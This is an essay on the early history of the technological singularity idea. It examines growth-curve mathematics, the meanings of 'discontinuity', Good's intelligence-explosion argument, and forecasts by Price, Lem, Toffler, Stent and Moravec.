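# The technological singularity before Kurzweil: where the idea came from, and what its comparisons with chain reactions and phase transitions support

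## Growth curves, singularities and four kinds of discontinuity

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress breaks the pattern of earlier history. Some authors mean that progress becomes infinitely fast, others that machines or altered humans overtake human intelligence, and others only that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of such a point in the 1950s, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its name in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

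The term "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. Writers have also borrowed the concepts of the nuclear chain reaction, the phase transition (such as the freezing of water) and the sudden reorganisation of systems far from equilibrium. A borrowed concept supports a forecast only if technology shares the features that make the original behave as it does. Checking this requires clear definitions, because people use "singularity" loosely. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings and remarked that few if any people find the most literal one, infinite progress in a finite time, plausible. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core sense, in which machines design better machines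 and intelligence runs away, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

### Singular points in mathematics and physics

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function is infinite, undefined or otherwise badly behaved. The function 1/x grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. A function can also have a singularity while staying finite, such as a jump from one value to another or a corner where its slope is undefined.

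Physicists encounter singularities in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The usual criterion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), is a path through space and time that ends, so that an observer could follow it for only a finite time. The curvature of spacetime may grow without bound along the path. Many physicists conclude that the theory no longer describes nature there. Weatherall (2022), in *Where Does General Relativity Break Down?*, writes that even someone who holds the theory to be approximately true should not conclude that truly singular behaviour is physically possible. This is the common view, but Crowther and De Haro (2021), in *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities*, found that while some physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to remove singularities, others see reasons to keep certain singularities,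 and still others attach no significance to them.

For technology, the common view is the sensible starting point. An equation for progress that gives infinity on some date is almost certainly wrong about that date, and probably about some period before it. The equation doesn't determine how long that period is or what happens instead.

### One equation and its curves

A single equation covers most of what the later comparisons need:

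dA/dt = gA^p

Here A is the quantity being tracked (population, economic output, computing speed), dA/dt is how fast it rises, g sets the pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly the present level of A feeds back into further growth. If g = 0.07 a year and A = 1 at the start, A begins by growing at 7% a year for every value of p.

With p = 1, the speed of growth is proportional to the level, so A grows exponentially, as A = e^(0.07t). It doubles every 9.9 years, whether it starts from one or from a million. It reaches 2.01 at year 10 and 2.66 at year 14. Given enough time it will pass any number, but it is finite at every date.

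With p = 2, doubling A quadruples the speed of growth. The solution is a hyperbola, A = 1/(1 − 0.07t), which equals 3.33 in year 10 and 50 in year 14. At year 14.3 the denominator reaches zero and A becomes infinite, which is called a finite-time singularity. The first doubling takes 7.1 years, the next 3.6 and the next 1.8. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into 14.3 years.

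| Curve | Year 10 | Year 14 | Year 100 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (p = 1) | 2.01 | 2.66 | 1,097 | never |
| Hyperbolic (p = 1.5) | 2.37 | 3.84 | no value | year 28.6 |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 3.33 | 50 | no value | year 14.3 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 2.01 | 2.66 | 523 | never |

For any p above 1, A becomes infinite after a time 1/((p − 1)gA₀^(p−1)), where A₀ is its starting level. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) derives this result for a model in which AI takes over the design of AI once it matches its human engineers. In the present example, the singularity is 143 years away if p = 1.1 and 14.3 years away if p = 2. Forecasting a date therefore requires a fairly precise value of p, especially near p = 1, where a small error moves the date by decades or centuries.

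Some economists have ruled out p above 1 on principle. Sandberg describes a paper in which knowledge must never become infinite in finite time and must never have been exactly zero at a finite date in the past. Values of p below 1 fail the second condition (with p = 0.5 the curve above is at zero 28.6 years before the start), which leaves only the exponential. Sandberg objects that nobody should require such an abstract model to hold for all time. A hyperbola may describe the present and the near future well and stop applying later, as other factors come into play. That seems right, so the impossibility of infinite knowledge is a poor argument against hyperbolic growth over a limited period.

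Faster-than-exponential growth need not lead to infinity either. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces A^p with an arbitrary function f(A) and adds up the time the curve spends on each small step upwards, which is the integral of 1/f(A). If the total time from the starting level to infinity is finite, there is a singularity. For 0.07A² the total comes to 14.3 years, as before. For A log A it is infinite, although a quantity that grows by this rule overtakes every exponential. Kurzweil, as Ord notes, preferred the A log A form because it avoids infinite knowledge. Ord's practical warning concerns growth rates: a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after looks explosive, yet if the pattern continues it follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and has no singularity. "Super-exponential" is the term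 for all growth of this kind, with or without an infinite value at the end. (Ord also finds that a fixed minimum delay in the feedback loop rules the infinity out altogether.)

The remaining curve in the table is the logistic, which follows dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1, so the logistic is nearly identical to an exponential. With a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic reaches 2.012 in year 10 and the exponential 2.014. That is a difference of about one part in a thousand, and no statistic of technical progress is that accurate. Even at year 50 the gap is only 3% (32.1 against 33.1), and the logistic does not reach its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, until about year 99.

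A dispute over AI progress shows this difficulty in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time human experts need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends an exponential fit and rejects a logistic one, because METR had seen no slowing and because tiny differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic to 15 leading models from METR's data. It matched the data more closely than METR's exponential, and its inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past. They conceded that data alone could not rule out either curve.

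A later measurement exceeded the ceiling fitted in the preprint. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and GPT-5, released two months after the fitted inflection date, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling cannot have been much above four and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, tested on a somewhat larger set of tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the confidence interval for its horizon as 5 to 66 hours, which is entirely above that ceiling. But a logistic with a higher ceiling would fit the new point too, and an interval that wide hardly helps to distinguish steady growth from acceleration.

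Several logistic curves in succession can also look like one long exponential. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for technologies whose effects multiply, where each new component takes over as the last one levels off. Growth then continues only as long as new components keep arriving. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, likewise drew the improvement of computer hardware as a line on top of the curves of individual technologies.

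Hyperbolic growth can also have a ceiling. Multiplying the p = 2 equation by the same bracket, (1 − A/1,000), keeps the curve within half a percent of the pure hyperbola up to year 10. The curve then rises from 50 to 900 in about four months, shortly after year 14, and flattens out. This fits the view of Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in a passage that both Sandberg and Kendiukhov quote, that singularities are idealisations that never occur but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". With a ceiling of 5 instead of 1,000, however, the same early acceleration would fade after a few more years without any dramatic change. The pure hyperbola is certain to fail in both cases, but the size of the change depends on the ceiling, which the early data do not show.

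### Four meanings of "discontinuity"

Writers who expect a singularity usually expect a discontinuity, a break in the trend. "Discontinuity" can mean an infinite value, a jump in level, a change in growth rate or a loss of predictability, and evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another.

Suppose the exponential curve above doubles overnight at year 10, from 2.01 to 4.03, and then continues to grow at 7% a year as before. This is a jump in level. The quantity stays finite, and the jump surprises nobody if the engineers announced the date in advance. A jump is best measured in years of ordinary progress, and this one delivers 9.9 years' worth at once. People also call a rise a jump when the available records are too infrequent to show the steps in between. Annual statistics of the capped hyperbola would show 42 in year 14 and 1,000 in year 15, though the curve between them is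 smooth.

When a growth rate changes, the level does not jump, but the curve becomes steeper or shallower from then on. The economist Robin Hanson sees two such changes in human history. According to his figures, as quoted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The second change, a sixtyfold acceleration, was enormous for the people who lived through it, yet every quantity stayed finite and output never had to jump from one day to the next. On a much smaller scale, the online post *METR Time Horizons* describes a shift in AI time horizons from doubling every seven months to doubling every three and a half. A change in growth rate can also be foreseen. A firm that plans to double its research staff next year, for example, may know the new rate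 in advance.

Prediction can fail even when nothing is growing. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's example of a position on a watershed, where an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys one ends up in. Prediction can also fail during steady growth because of who is acting. Sandberg describes a model, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. Observers are poor at telling apart degrees of less-than-human intelligence, so they notice little for a long time, and then the line crosses the narrow human range and continues upward. People would then face minds they could not predict, although machine intelligence had risen without any acceleration, jump or infinity.

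The last kind of discontinuity is an infinite value, which hardly anyone expects in a physical quantity. Chalmers and Hutter both hold that the laws of physics probably forbid a singularity in the strict sense. But Chalmers doubts that human brains come anywhere near the physical limits, so machines might still go far beyond human capacity, and Hutter writes that today's computers are very far below them. An infinite value can, however, come from the way people measure a system, even if the system itself never jumps, changes its pace or surprises anyone.

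### When the scale makes the singularity

Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. With the numbers from above, a machine fails at every task at the start, and its failure rate then falls by seven percentage points a year. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% over 14.3 years. The mean time between failures, counted here as the average number of tasks per failure, is 1 at the start, 3.33 at year 10 (when the machine fails 30% of the time), 50 at year 14 (when it fails 2% of the time) and infinity at year 14.3. This curve is exactly the p = 2 hyperbola, but it reaches infinity only because the machine has stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

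Physicists call an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates a coordinate singularity, and one that no change of coordinates can remove an essential singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained both. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from within which nothing can escape, came from the coordinates and that the one at the centre was essential.

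Some changes of scale preserve a singularity. If A goes to infinity, so does its logarithm, on the same date. The hyperbola's logarithm is only 3.9 at year 14 but still becomes infinite at year 14.3. The infinity disappears only when the new scale maps an infinite range onto a finite one, as reliability does. Whether growth looks exponential depends more on the scale, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Ord points to chess programs, whose progress can correctly be described as linear in Elo points, the usual rating, or as exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

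Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because it settles disputes over thresholds, since an infinite intelligence would have passed all of them. But this holds only for thresholds on the scale used to measure intelligence. For example, Ord describes METR's time horizon as "somewhat like" a mean time between failures, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and the model might still lack abilities that the test leaves out. The shape of the trend also depends on the measure. The online post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with human reliability at each task length instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. For the same models, the resulting curve is much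 steeper and fits a super-exponential better.

### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

Some critics doubt that an idea with so many meanings is coherent at all. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, answers that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, meaning minds so far beyond the human range that ordinary measures of intelligence no longer make sense. This describes well what most advocates have in mind and shows how much they have to establish, but it does not fit every account. Sandberg's straight-line model does not involve acceleration, and Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change of any observable quantity in finite time, which need not involve intelligence.

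Of the three elements, a growth curve can show only acceleration by itself. Whether it can show superintelligence depends on what the vertical axis measures. A plot of computing speed or world output doesn't mark the human level, and according to Eden, tests such as IQ stop being meaningful at that level. Past data can reveal a discontinuity in the sense of a jump or a change of growth rate that has already happened. But Eden means a turning point in human history, and explains it by comparison with the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. That claim is about what people will be able to foresee, so extending a fitted line, even one that runs to infinity, doesn't directly test it.

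The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden treats as one of the strongest critics of the singularity idea, accepts that change is accelerating and expects superintelligence. He traces a rise in the flow of energy through each gram of a system, from galaxies to living things, societies and machines, but sees no reason to call the next step more important than the earlier ones.

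## The 1950s and 1960s: von Neumann's remark and Good's intelligence explosion

Eden finds three elements in modern accounts of the singularity, and all three (acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence) were in print by 1965. The word "singularity" and the mechanism now associated with it came from different authors. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, in a single sentence about a conversation with von Neumann. The statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and called the result an explosion. In the same years, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the novelist Stanisław Lem argued that the growth of science would have to level off.

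### One sentence about a conversation

In *John von Neumann*, a tribute for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with von Neumann, his friend of 25 years, about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam writes that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

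Ulam gives no date for the conversation or for the singularity, and no cause apart from the acceleration itself. He does not mention machines that are more intelligent than people. Later in the article he describes von Neumann's work on computers and his unfinished theory of automata, but he does not connect either with this conversation. It is also uncertain which of the two men came up with the phrase, because Ulam puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence just before but uses none here. The letters and draft in Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) do not show which man it was. The sentence already had its final wording in the draft, and Ulam told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957 that he had written the draft in haste.

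"Essential singularity" is a technical term in the mathematics of complex numbers. Close to such a point, a function comes as near as one likes to every possible value, as e^(1/x) does near zero when x can be any complex number, whereas 1/x simply grows large there. Read literally, the phrase suggests a loss of predictability more than infinite speed. But this reading should not be given much weight, because the remark may have been ironic. In the next paragraph, Ulam recalls von Neumann's "often ironical" comments on history, which von Neumann put in mathematical language.

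The conversation could also have been about war. Ulam reports that von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War had been remarkably good, but that afterwards he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. He was wrong, and Ulam suspected that he had taken too rational a view of history, perhaps because of his work on game theory. The remark shows that two eminent mathematicians discussed technical progress in terms of a singularity before 1957, but it is no evidence that von Neumann expected superhuman machines. Vinge gave "singularity" that meaning in the 1980s.

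### Three versions of Good's explosion

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing breaking German codes during the war, first set out his idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mostly about the brain and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. On the last page, Good imagines a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that is good enough for people to put it to work designing a better one. At that point, he says, an "explosion" will clearly occur. He predicts that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work. He says that whether this leads to utopia or human extermination will depend on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

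The lecture also gives a second, separate reason to expect a sudden change. Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it came near a "critical size", a phrase that recalls the atomic pile to which Turing had compared the mind. If so, very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. This reason is independent of the first, because a threshold would produce a jump in machine ability even if no machine ever designed another, and machines could improve their successors at an accelerating rate without any threshold.

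Good offers hardly any evidence for the threshold. He does mention, while discussing how hard the task is, that a chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as a human's. This might mean that a small increase in size makes an enormous difference, or that size is not what matters. He concludes that research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers is especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

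Good described the steps in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in 1962. He suggested that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. There would then "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". In a note, Good explained that "explosive" meant far faster than ever before in any science, and referred back to a remark he had published in 1951. He was describing a change in growth rate, which does not require anything to become infinite.

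Despite the word "unquestionably", Good raised some doubts himself. Machines might have a "ceiling", so that they could translate languages, retrieve information and write uninspired poetry, but no more. The main hope for an explosion would then be specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. In another note he considered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, as a business or a country can, which would explain why people are not more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, such as that human neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise, and the head as large as the body can carry. Neither limit would apply to a machine. An editor of the volume also objected that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time, even with a very good artificial intelligence.

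The best-known version came next, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to its opening note, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. It is again mostly about the brain, in particular how groups of neurons might store meanings and memories. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value fills about four of its more than fifty pages. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

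### The premise that Good left out

The argument that follows is only a few lines long. With the missing step added, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. *Unstated:* each round of design yields enough improvement, soon enough, to drive the next.
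5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition already implies that human intelligence would be left behind, since an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human before it designs anything. His claim that an intelligence explosion would follow still needs an argument.

The third step is less obvious than it looks, because the machine has to design one better than itself. Good presumably reasoned that since human beings had been able to design the first ultraintelligent machine, a far superior designer should be able to go further. This assumes that a better machine is possible, and it compares the machine with the wrong designer. Good defines the machine as surpassing any one person, but building it takes thousands of people, using tools that others made before them. A machine could outclass each of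 them and still be slower than all of them together. The 1962 essay suggests an answer. Machines could exchange thoughts much faster than a human committee, which relies on speech, and could combine to act as one. A large group of them would then be a fairer match for the group that built the first.

An explosion need not follow even if every machine can design a better one. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successor scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the scores approach 120 but never pass it. If every gain is 10 points, the tenth successor scores 200. If each gain is one and a half times the last, the tenth successor scores about 1,230. Both Good and Ulam had published on the mathematics of such multiplying chains. The length of each round also matters. If every gain is 10 points, but the first round takes a year and each later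 round takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth successor arrives after 1,023 years. Good's premises are consistent with all of these cases. Yudkowsky, who begins from Good's paragraph, treats this as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence is gained by using intelligence to improve itself.

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it is obedient enough to explain how people can control it. Some quotations omit this condition. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes a passage in which Good also considers it "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

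No ultraintelligent machine was built by the end of the century. Good had put the odds at only slightly better than even, so this failure alone doesn't discredit him, but his earlier dates had failed too. In the IBM lecture he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In the 1962 essay he guessed 1978 for the whole development. He supported these guesses mainly by comparing electronics with the brain. The cortex has some ten billion neurons, but electronic components would be perhaps a million times as fast. This comparison is little help in estimating how long it takes to find out what the components should do, and Good himself thought that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both.

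The failed dates don't test the argument itself, which only concerns what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists. They do show that the argument is little help in predicting when such a machine will be built, since it would have been just as strong or weak if Good had written "within the twenty-third century".

### Price and Lem on the saturation of science

Human science already had a feedback loop of the kind Good described, because discoveries lead to further discoveries and attract more scientists. Price had measured the resulting growth. According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price's 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* reported that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. In their foreword to the enlarged edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the sociologist Robert Merton and the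 information scientist Eugene Garfield put the total growth of science at five orders of magnitude in three centuries. The figures are roughly consistent, since a hundred-thousandfold increase is 16.6 doublings, or about 250 years at 15 years each.

Price then worked out how long this growth could continue. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, he wrote that another two orders of magnitude would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", and spending twice as much money on them as there was. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years at the rate he had found. He concluded that "scientific doomsday", by which he meant the end of exponential growth and its bend into a logistic curve, was less than a century away.

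This is a much stronger argument for a ceiling than fitting a logistic curve to early data, because Price derived his ceiling from the number of people rather than from the curve itself. Exponential growth must therefore end, though it could slow long before reaching that limit.

In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem (1964) made the same case and drew more dramatic consequences. His argument was not independent of Price's, since his notes cite an earlier book by Price. Lem wrote that at the current pace, every inhabitant of the Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. This is inconsistent with his own figures. He has the number of scientists double every ten years, which multiplies it by 32 in fifty years, so about one person in 32 would already have had to be a scientist. But the argument hardly depends on the starting point. If only one person in a thousand was a scientist, the limit was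 ten doublings away, which is only a century. Lem expected the growth to slow 30 to 70 years after he wrote, between about 1994 and 2034.

Lem described science as a channel that carries information between a civilisation and the world, with each scientist able to carry only a limited amount. More information calls for more scientists, who produce more information, and so on until there is nobody left to recruit. In the English translation, Lem calls this the "megabyte bomb"; it is also known as the "megabit bomb". He compared it to a star that burns up its matter in a single flare, then raised the objection that a civilisation, unlike a star, can switch to new sources of energy. He accepted that the comparison was a simplification. Science would go on after the bend, but scientists would have to neglect more and more questions.

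Lem feared that people would neglect the wrong fields. If a lottery has a million tickets and a thousand of them win, he wrote, someone who buys only half the tickets may find no winner. This greatly overstates the risk, because if the winners are scattered at random, the chance of missing them all is roughly one in 2^1000. The danger is serious only if the valuable discoveries are concentrated in the fields that get dropped, which may happen when discoveries depend on one another.

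None of this refutes Good directly. Price's ceiling is set by the supply of people, whereas machines can be made in factories. Lem considered an "army of artificial scientists" but decided that it would only defer the crisis, because their number could not grow without limit either. That rules out infinite growth, but an intelligence explosion needs only a limit that is far enough away, and Lem gave no reason to think that the new one would be close. He also discussed an "intelligence amplifier", an idea he took from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Just as a machine can multiply a worker's strength a hundredfold, an amplifier might give its user an IQ of 10,000. Lem thought this possible in principle, though nobody could program such a device in the ordinary way. Its builders would have to treat it as a "black box" and judge it by its results.

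Lem mentions, almost in passing, that the number of scientists doubled every ten years but the number of discoveries only every thirty. This poses the greater difficulty for Good, because it means that over thirty years, eight times as many scientists made only twice as many discoveries. If artificial scientists faced the same returns, their number would also have to grow eightfold for each doubling of discoveries, and Good's unstated premise would be in doubt. But Lem's figures are rough, and they don't account for how well the scientists thought. A machine that thinks better than any human might achieve more than eight additional people could. Neither Lem nor Good had any measurement of what better thinking, rather than more thinkers, would yield.

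## The 1970s and 1980s: how the singularity got its name and meaning

Price had shown academic readers how fast science was growing. In 1970, *Future Shock*, by the American writer Alvin Toffler, brought the idea of accelerating change to a mass audience. The book went through ten printings in its first six months. Toffler was concerned with how people would cope with it. Over the next two decades, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated when computers would match the human brain, and Vinge gave the name "singularity" to what he thought would follow.

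### Acceleration and its limits around 1970

Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent 650 of them in caves, and most of the goods in daily use appeared in the last one. He explained the acceleration as a loop in which someone has an idea, the idea is put to use, and the result spreads through society and prompts further ideas. The loop speeds up as each stage gets shorter. The average time between first sale and peak production was 34 years for a group of household appliances introduced in the United States before 1920, and eight years for a group introduced between 1939 and 1959.

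This is a feedback loop like Good's, but with human inventors in it, and Toffler's argument doesn't need machines that are cleverer than people. He worried about "future shock", a term he coined in 1965 for the stress and disorientation people suffer when change outruns their ability to adapt.

Some of Toffler's evidence for acceleration is weak. He notes that French industrial production rose by only 5% between 1910 and 1939 but by roughly 220% between 1948 and 1965. The first period includes a world war and the Depression, and the second is a recovery from another war. According to an essay on the website Resilience, Toffler built his case on the growth rates of the post-war boom, which was about to end. He also wrote that a graph of top travelling speeds would leap vertically off the page, from 100 mph in the 1880s to 400 mph in 1938 and 18,000 mph in orbit in the 1960s. But astronauts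 returning from the Moon had reached almost 25,000 mph by 1969, and nobody has travelled much faster since.

In 1972, a team using a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, about growth that runs into a fixed limit. Its first chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, retells a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. On day 29 it covers only half. The lily's growth rate never changes, so the suddenness comes entirely from the size of the pond. In one run of the model, population stays constant after 1975 but industry keeps growing exponentially until it uses up its resources and abruptly collapses. The team's main conclusion, as quoted in Wikipedia's *The Limits to Growth*, was that unchanged trends would reach the limits within a hundred years and probably end in a "rather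 sudden and uncontrollable decline". Exponential growth can therefore end in a fall as well as by levelling off gradually, as in a logistic curve.

In the same chapter, the team extended the growth rates of the 1960s to the year 2000, which gave Japan an income per head of $23,200 and the United States only $11,000. They told readers not to take these figures as predictions, but added that anyone who rejects such an extrapolation must specify which factor will change, by how much and when. This is a useful rule for forecasters, and it is fair to apply it to people who expect a trend to bend upwards, too.

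The molecular biologist Gunther Stent expected progress to stop. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he argued that progress depends on a drive to master nature, which parents instil in their children when life is hard. Progress makes life easier, so the drive fades, and faster progress therefore ends sooner. Stent saw the hippies around him in Berkeley as the first sign of this. He also thought the sciences were nearing their limits, because chemistry and biology had few deep problems left, physics was becoming too expensive and its aims unclear, and the human brain might not be suited to the mathematics of the future. Platt (1965) had already argued that the slowdown Price saw in research spending was becoming much more general.

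Kirkus Reviews called Stent's arguments "provocative but not conclusive". The best objection came from the chemist Richard Dickerson, whose review was paired with one by the biologist Max Delbrück. Dickerson argued that the invention of farming also freed people from a constant struggle for food. Some may have spent the extra time idle, but the surplus also supported craftsmen and led to writing and cities. He added that Stent was inconsistent in finding chemistry at a dead end because its subject is finite and physics at a dead end because its subject is infinite. Dickerson's case is persuasive against Stent's psychological argument, but it has less force against the suggestion that some problems are too hard for human brains.

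Vinge later accepted much of Stent's case for a future without superhuman minds. In such a future, he wrote in his 1993 essay, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He pointed out that Stent himself had said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn the forecast. Stent's limits come from human motives and brains, which a machine need not share. The limits in *The Limits to Growth* are different, because a more intelligent mind may find substitutes for a scarce metal but can't create more of it.

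### Moravec's arithmetic

In the mid-1970s, Moravec was at Stanford, trying to make a vehicle with a television camera find its way among obstacles. His program took several minutes to process each picture. He concluded that AI was making slow progress mainly because its computers were about a million times too weak. He first made this argument at length in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976).

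He derived the factor of a million in two ways. The first starts from the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so it carries an image of about a million points. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges, so it applies about a thousand operations to each image. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, took 160 seconds for one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then divided by 16, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture, and concluded that vision would take about 100,000 such computers. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he adds that vision takes up about a tenth of the brain, so matching the whole brain would take about a million.

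The second derivation treats each neuron as a switch. If the brain has 40 billion neurons and each can change state a thousand times a second, the brain handles 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 handled about ten million bits a second. The brain's rate is four million times the PDP-10's, a ratio Moravec treated as roughly a million.

The agreement between the two results is less impressive than it looks, because the division by 16 was a guess. Moravec also notes that counting all the ways of rewiring the computer's circuits, instead of only the programs it can run, makes the computer about a thousand times as powerful. The gap then shrinks from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand.

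Moravec used the falling price of electronics to estimate when computers would close the gap. A transistor cost $100 in 1951 and a twentieth of a cent in 1976, a fall of about a factor of ten every five years. In Moravec (1978), *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that a million small computers at $1,000 each would match a brain. He expected the price to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, because microcomputers were entering the mass market, and tenfold in the five years after that. This would cut the total from $1 billion to $1 million. If software kept pace, machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years, and 15 years later they would cost as much as a pocket calculator.

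The other 1978 essay allowed more time, and it also used an analogy with evolution to predict when machines would become intelligent. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, another 300 million to get to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to get to people. Technology had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so "truly smart machines" should arrive by 2010. The analogy provides almost no evidence for this date, because the only link between 30 years of engineering and 300 million years of evolution is that both sequences have evenly spaced steps.

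In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec looked back on how his estimates had changed. The table combines his account with the figures in the essays and in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

| Text | Power of the brain | When computers would match it |
|---|---|---|
| First version (1974), as Moravec recalled it | 1 trillion operations a second | in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
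| *Today's Computers* (1978) | 40 trillion bits a second | in ten years, for $1 million |
| *The Endless Frontier* (1978) | 40 trillion bits a second | by the 21st century, for $10 million |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion operations a second | before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| *Robot* (1999) | 100 trillion operations a second | by about 2030, for $1,000 |

The estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold between the first row and the last. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, an error of that size delays the date by only ten years, so the method gives a usable date for the hardware even with a poor estimate of the brain's power.

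The main hardware forecast in *Mind Children* came true early. In 2004, according to Moravec, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. No machine of human intelligence appeared that year, partly because nobody had bought such power for AI. By Moravec's account, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million operations a second from the 1950s until around 1990. As prices fell, laboratories mostly bought cheaper machines of the same speed.

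The more serious objection is that computing power might not be enough. An unsigned set of *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) survives in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser and probably wrote them. *Comments* argues that there was no guarantee existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. It also uses Moravec's own figures to argue against him. If vision takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed were all that was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision, though very slowly.

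This is a good argument, but it underrates how much slow computers hold back research. Moravec could judge a change to his program only after trying it on tens of pictures, and at 44 hours each, ten pictures would take more than 18 days. So a shortage of computing power may well have been why the ideas were missing. But it doesn't follow that the ideas would arrive soon after the power did, as Moravec's dates for thinking machines assume.

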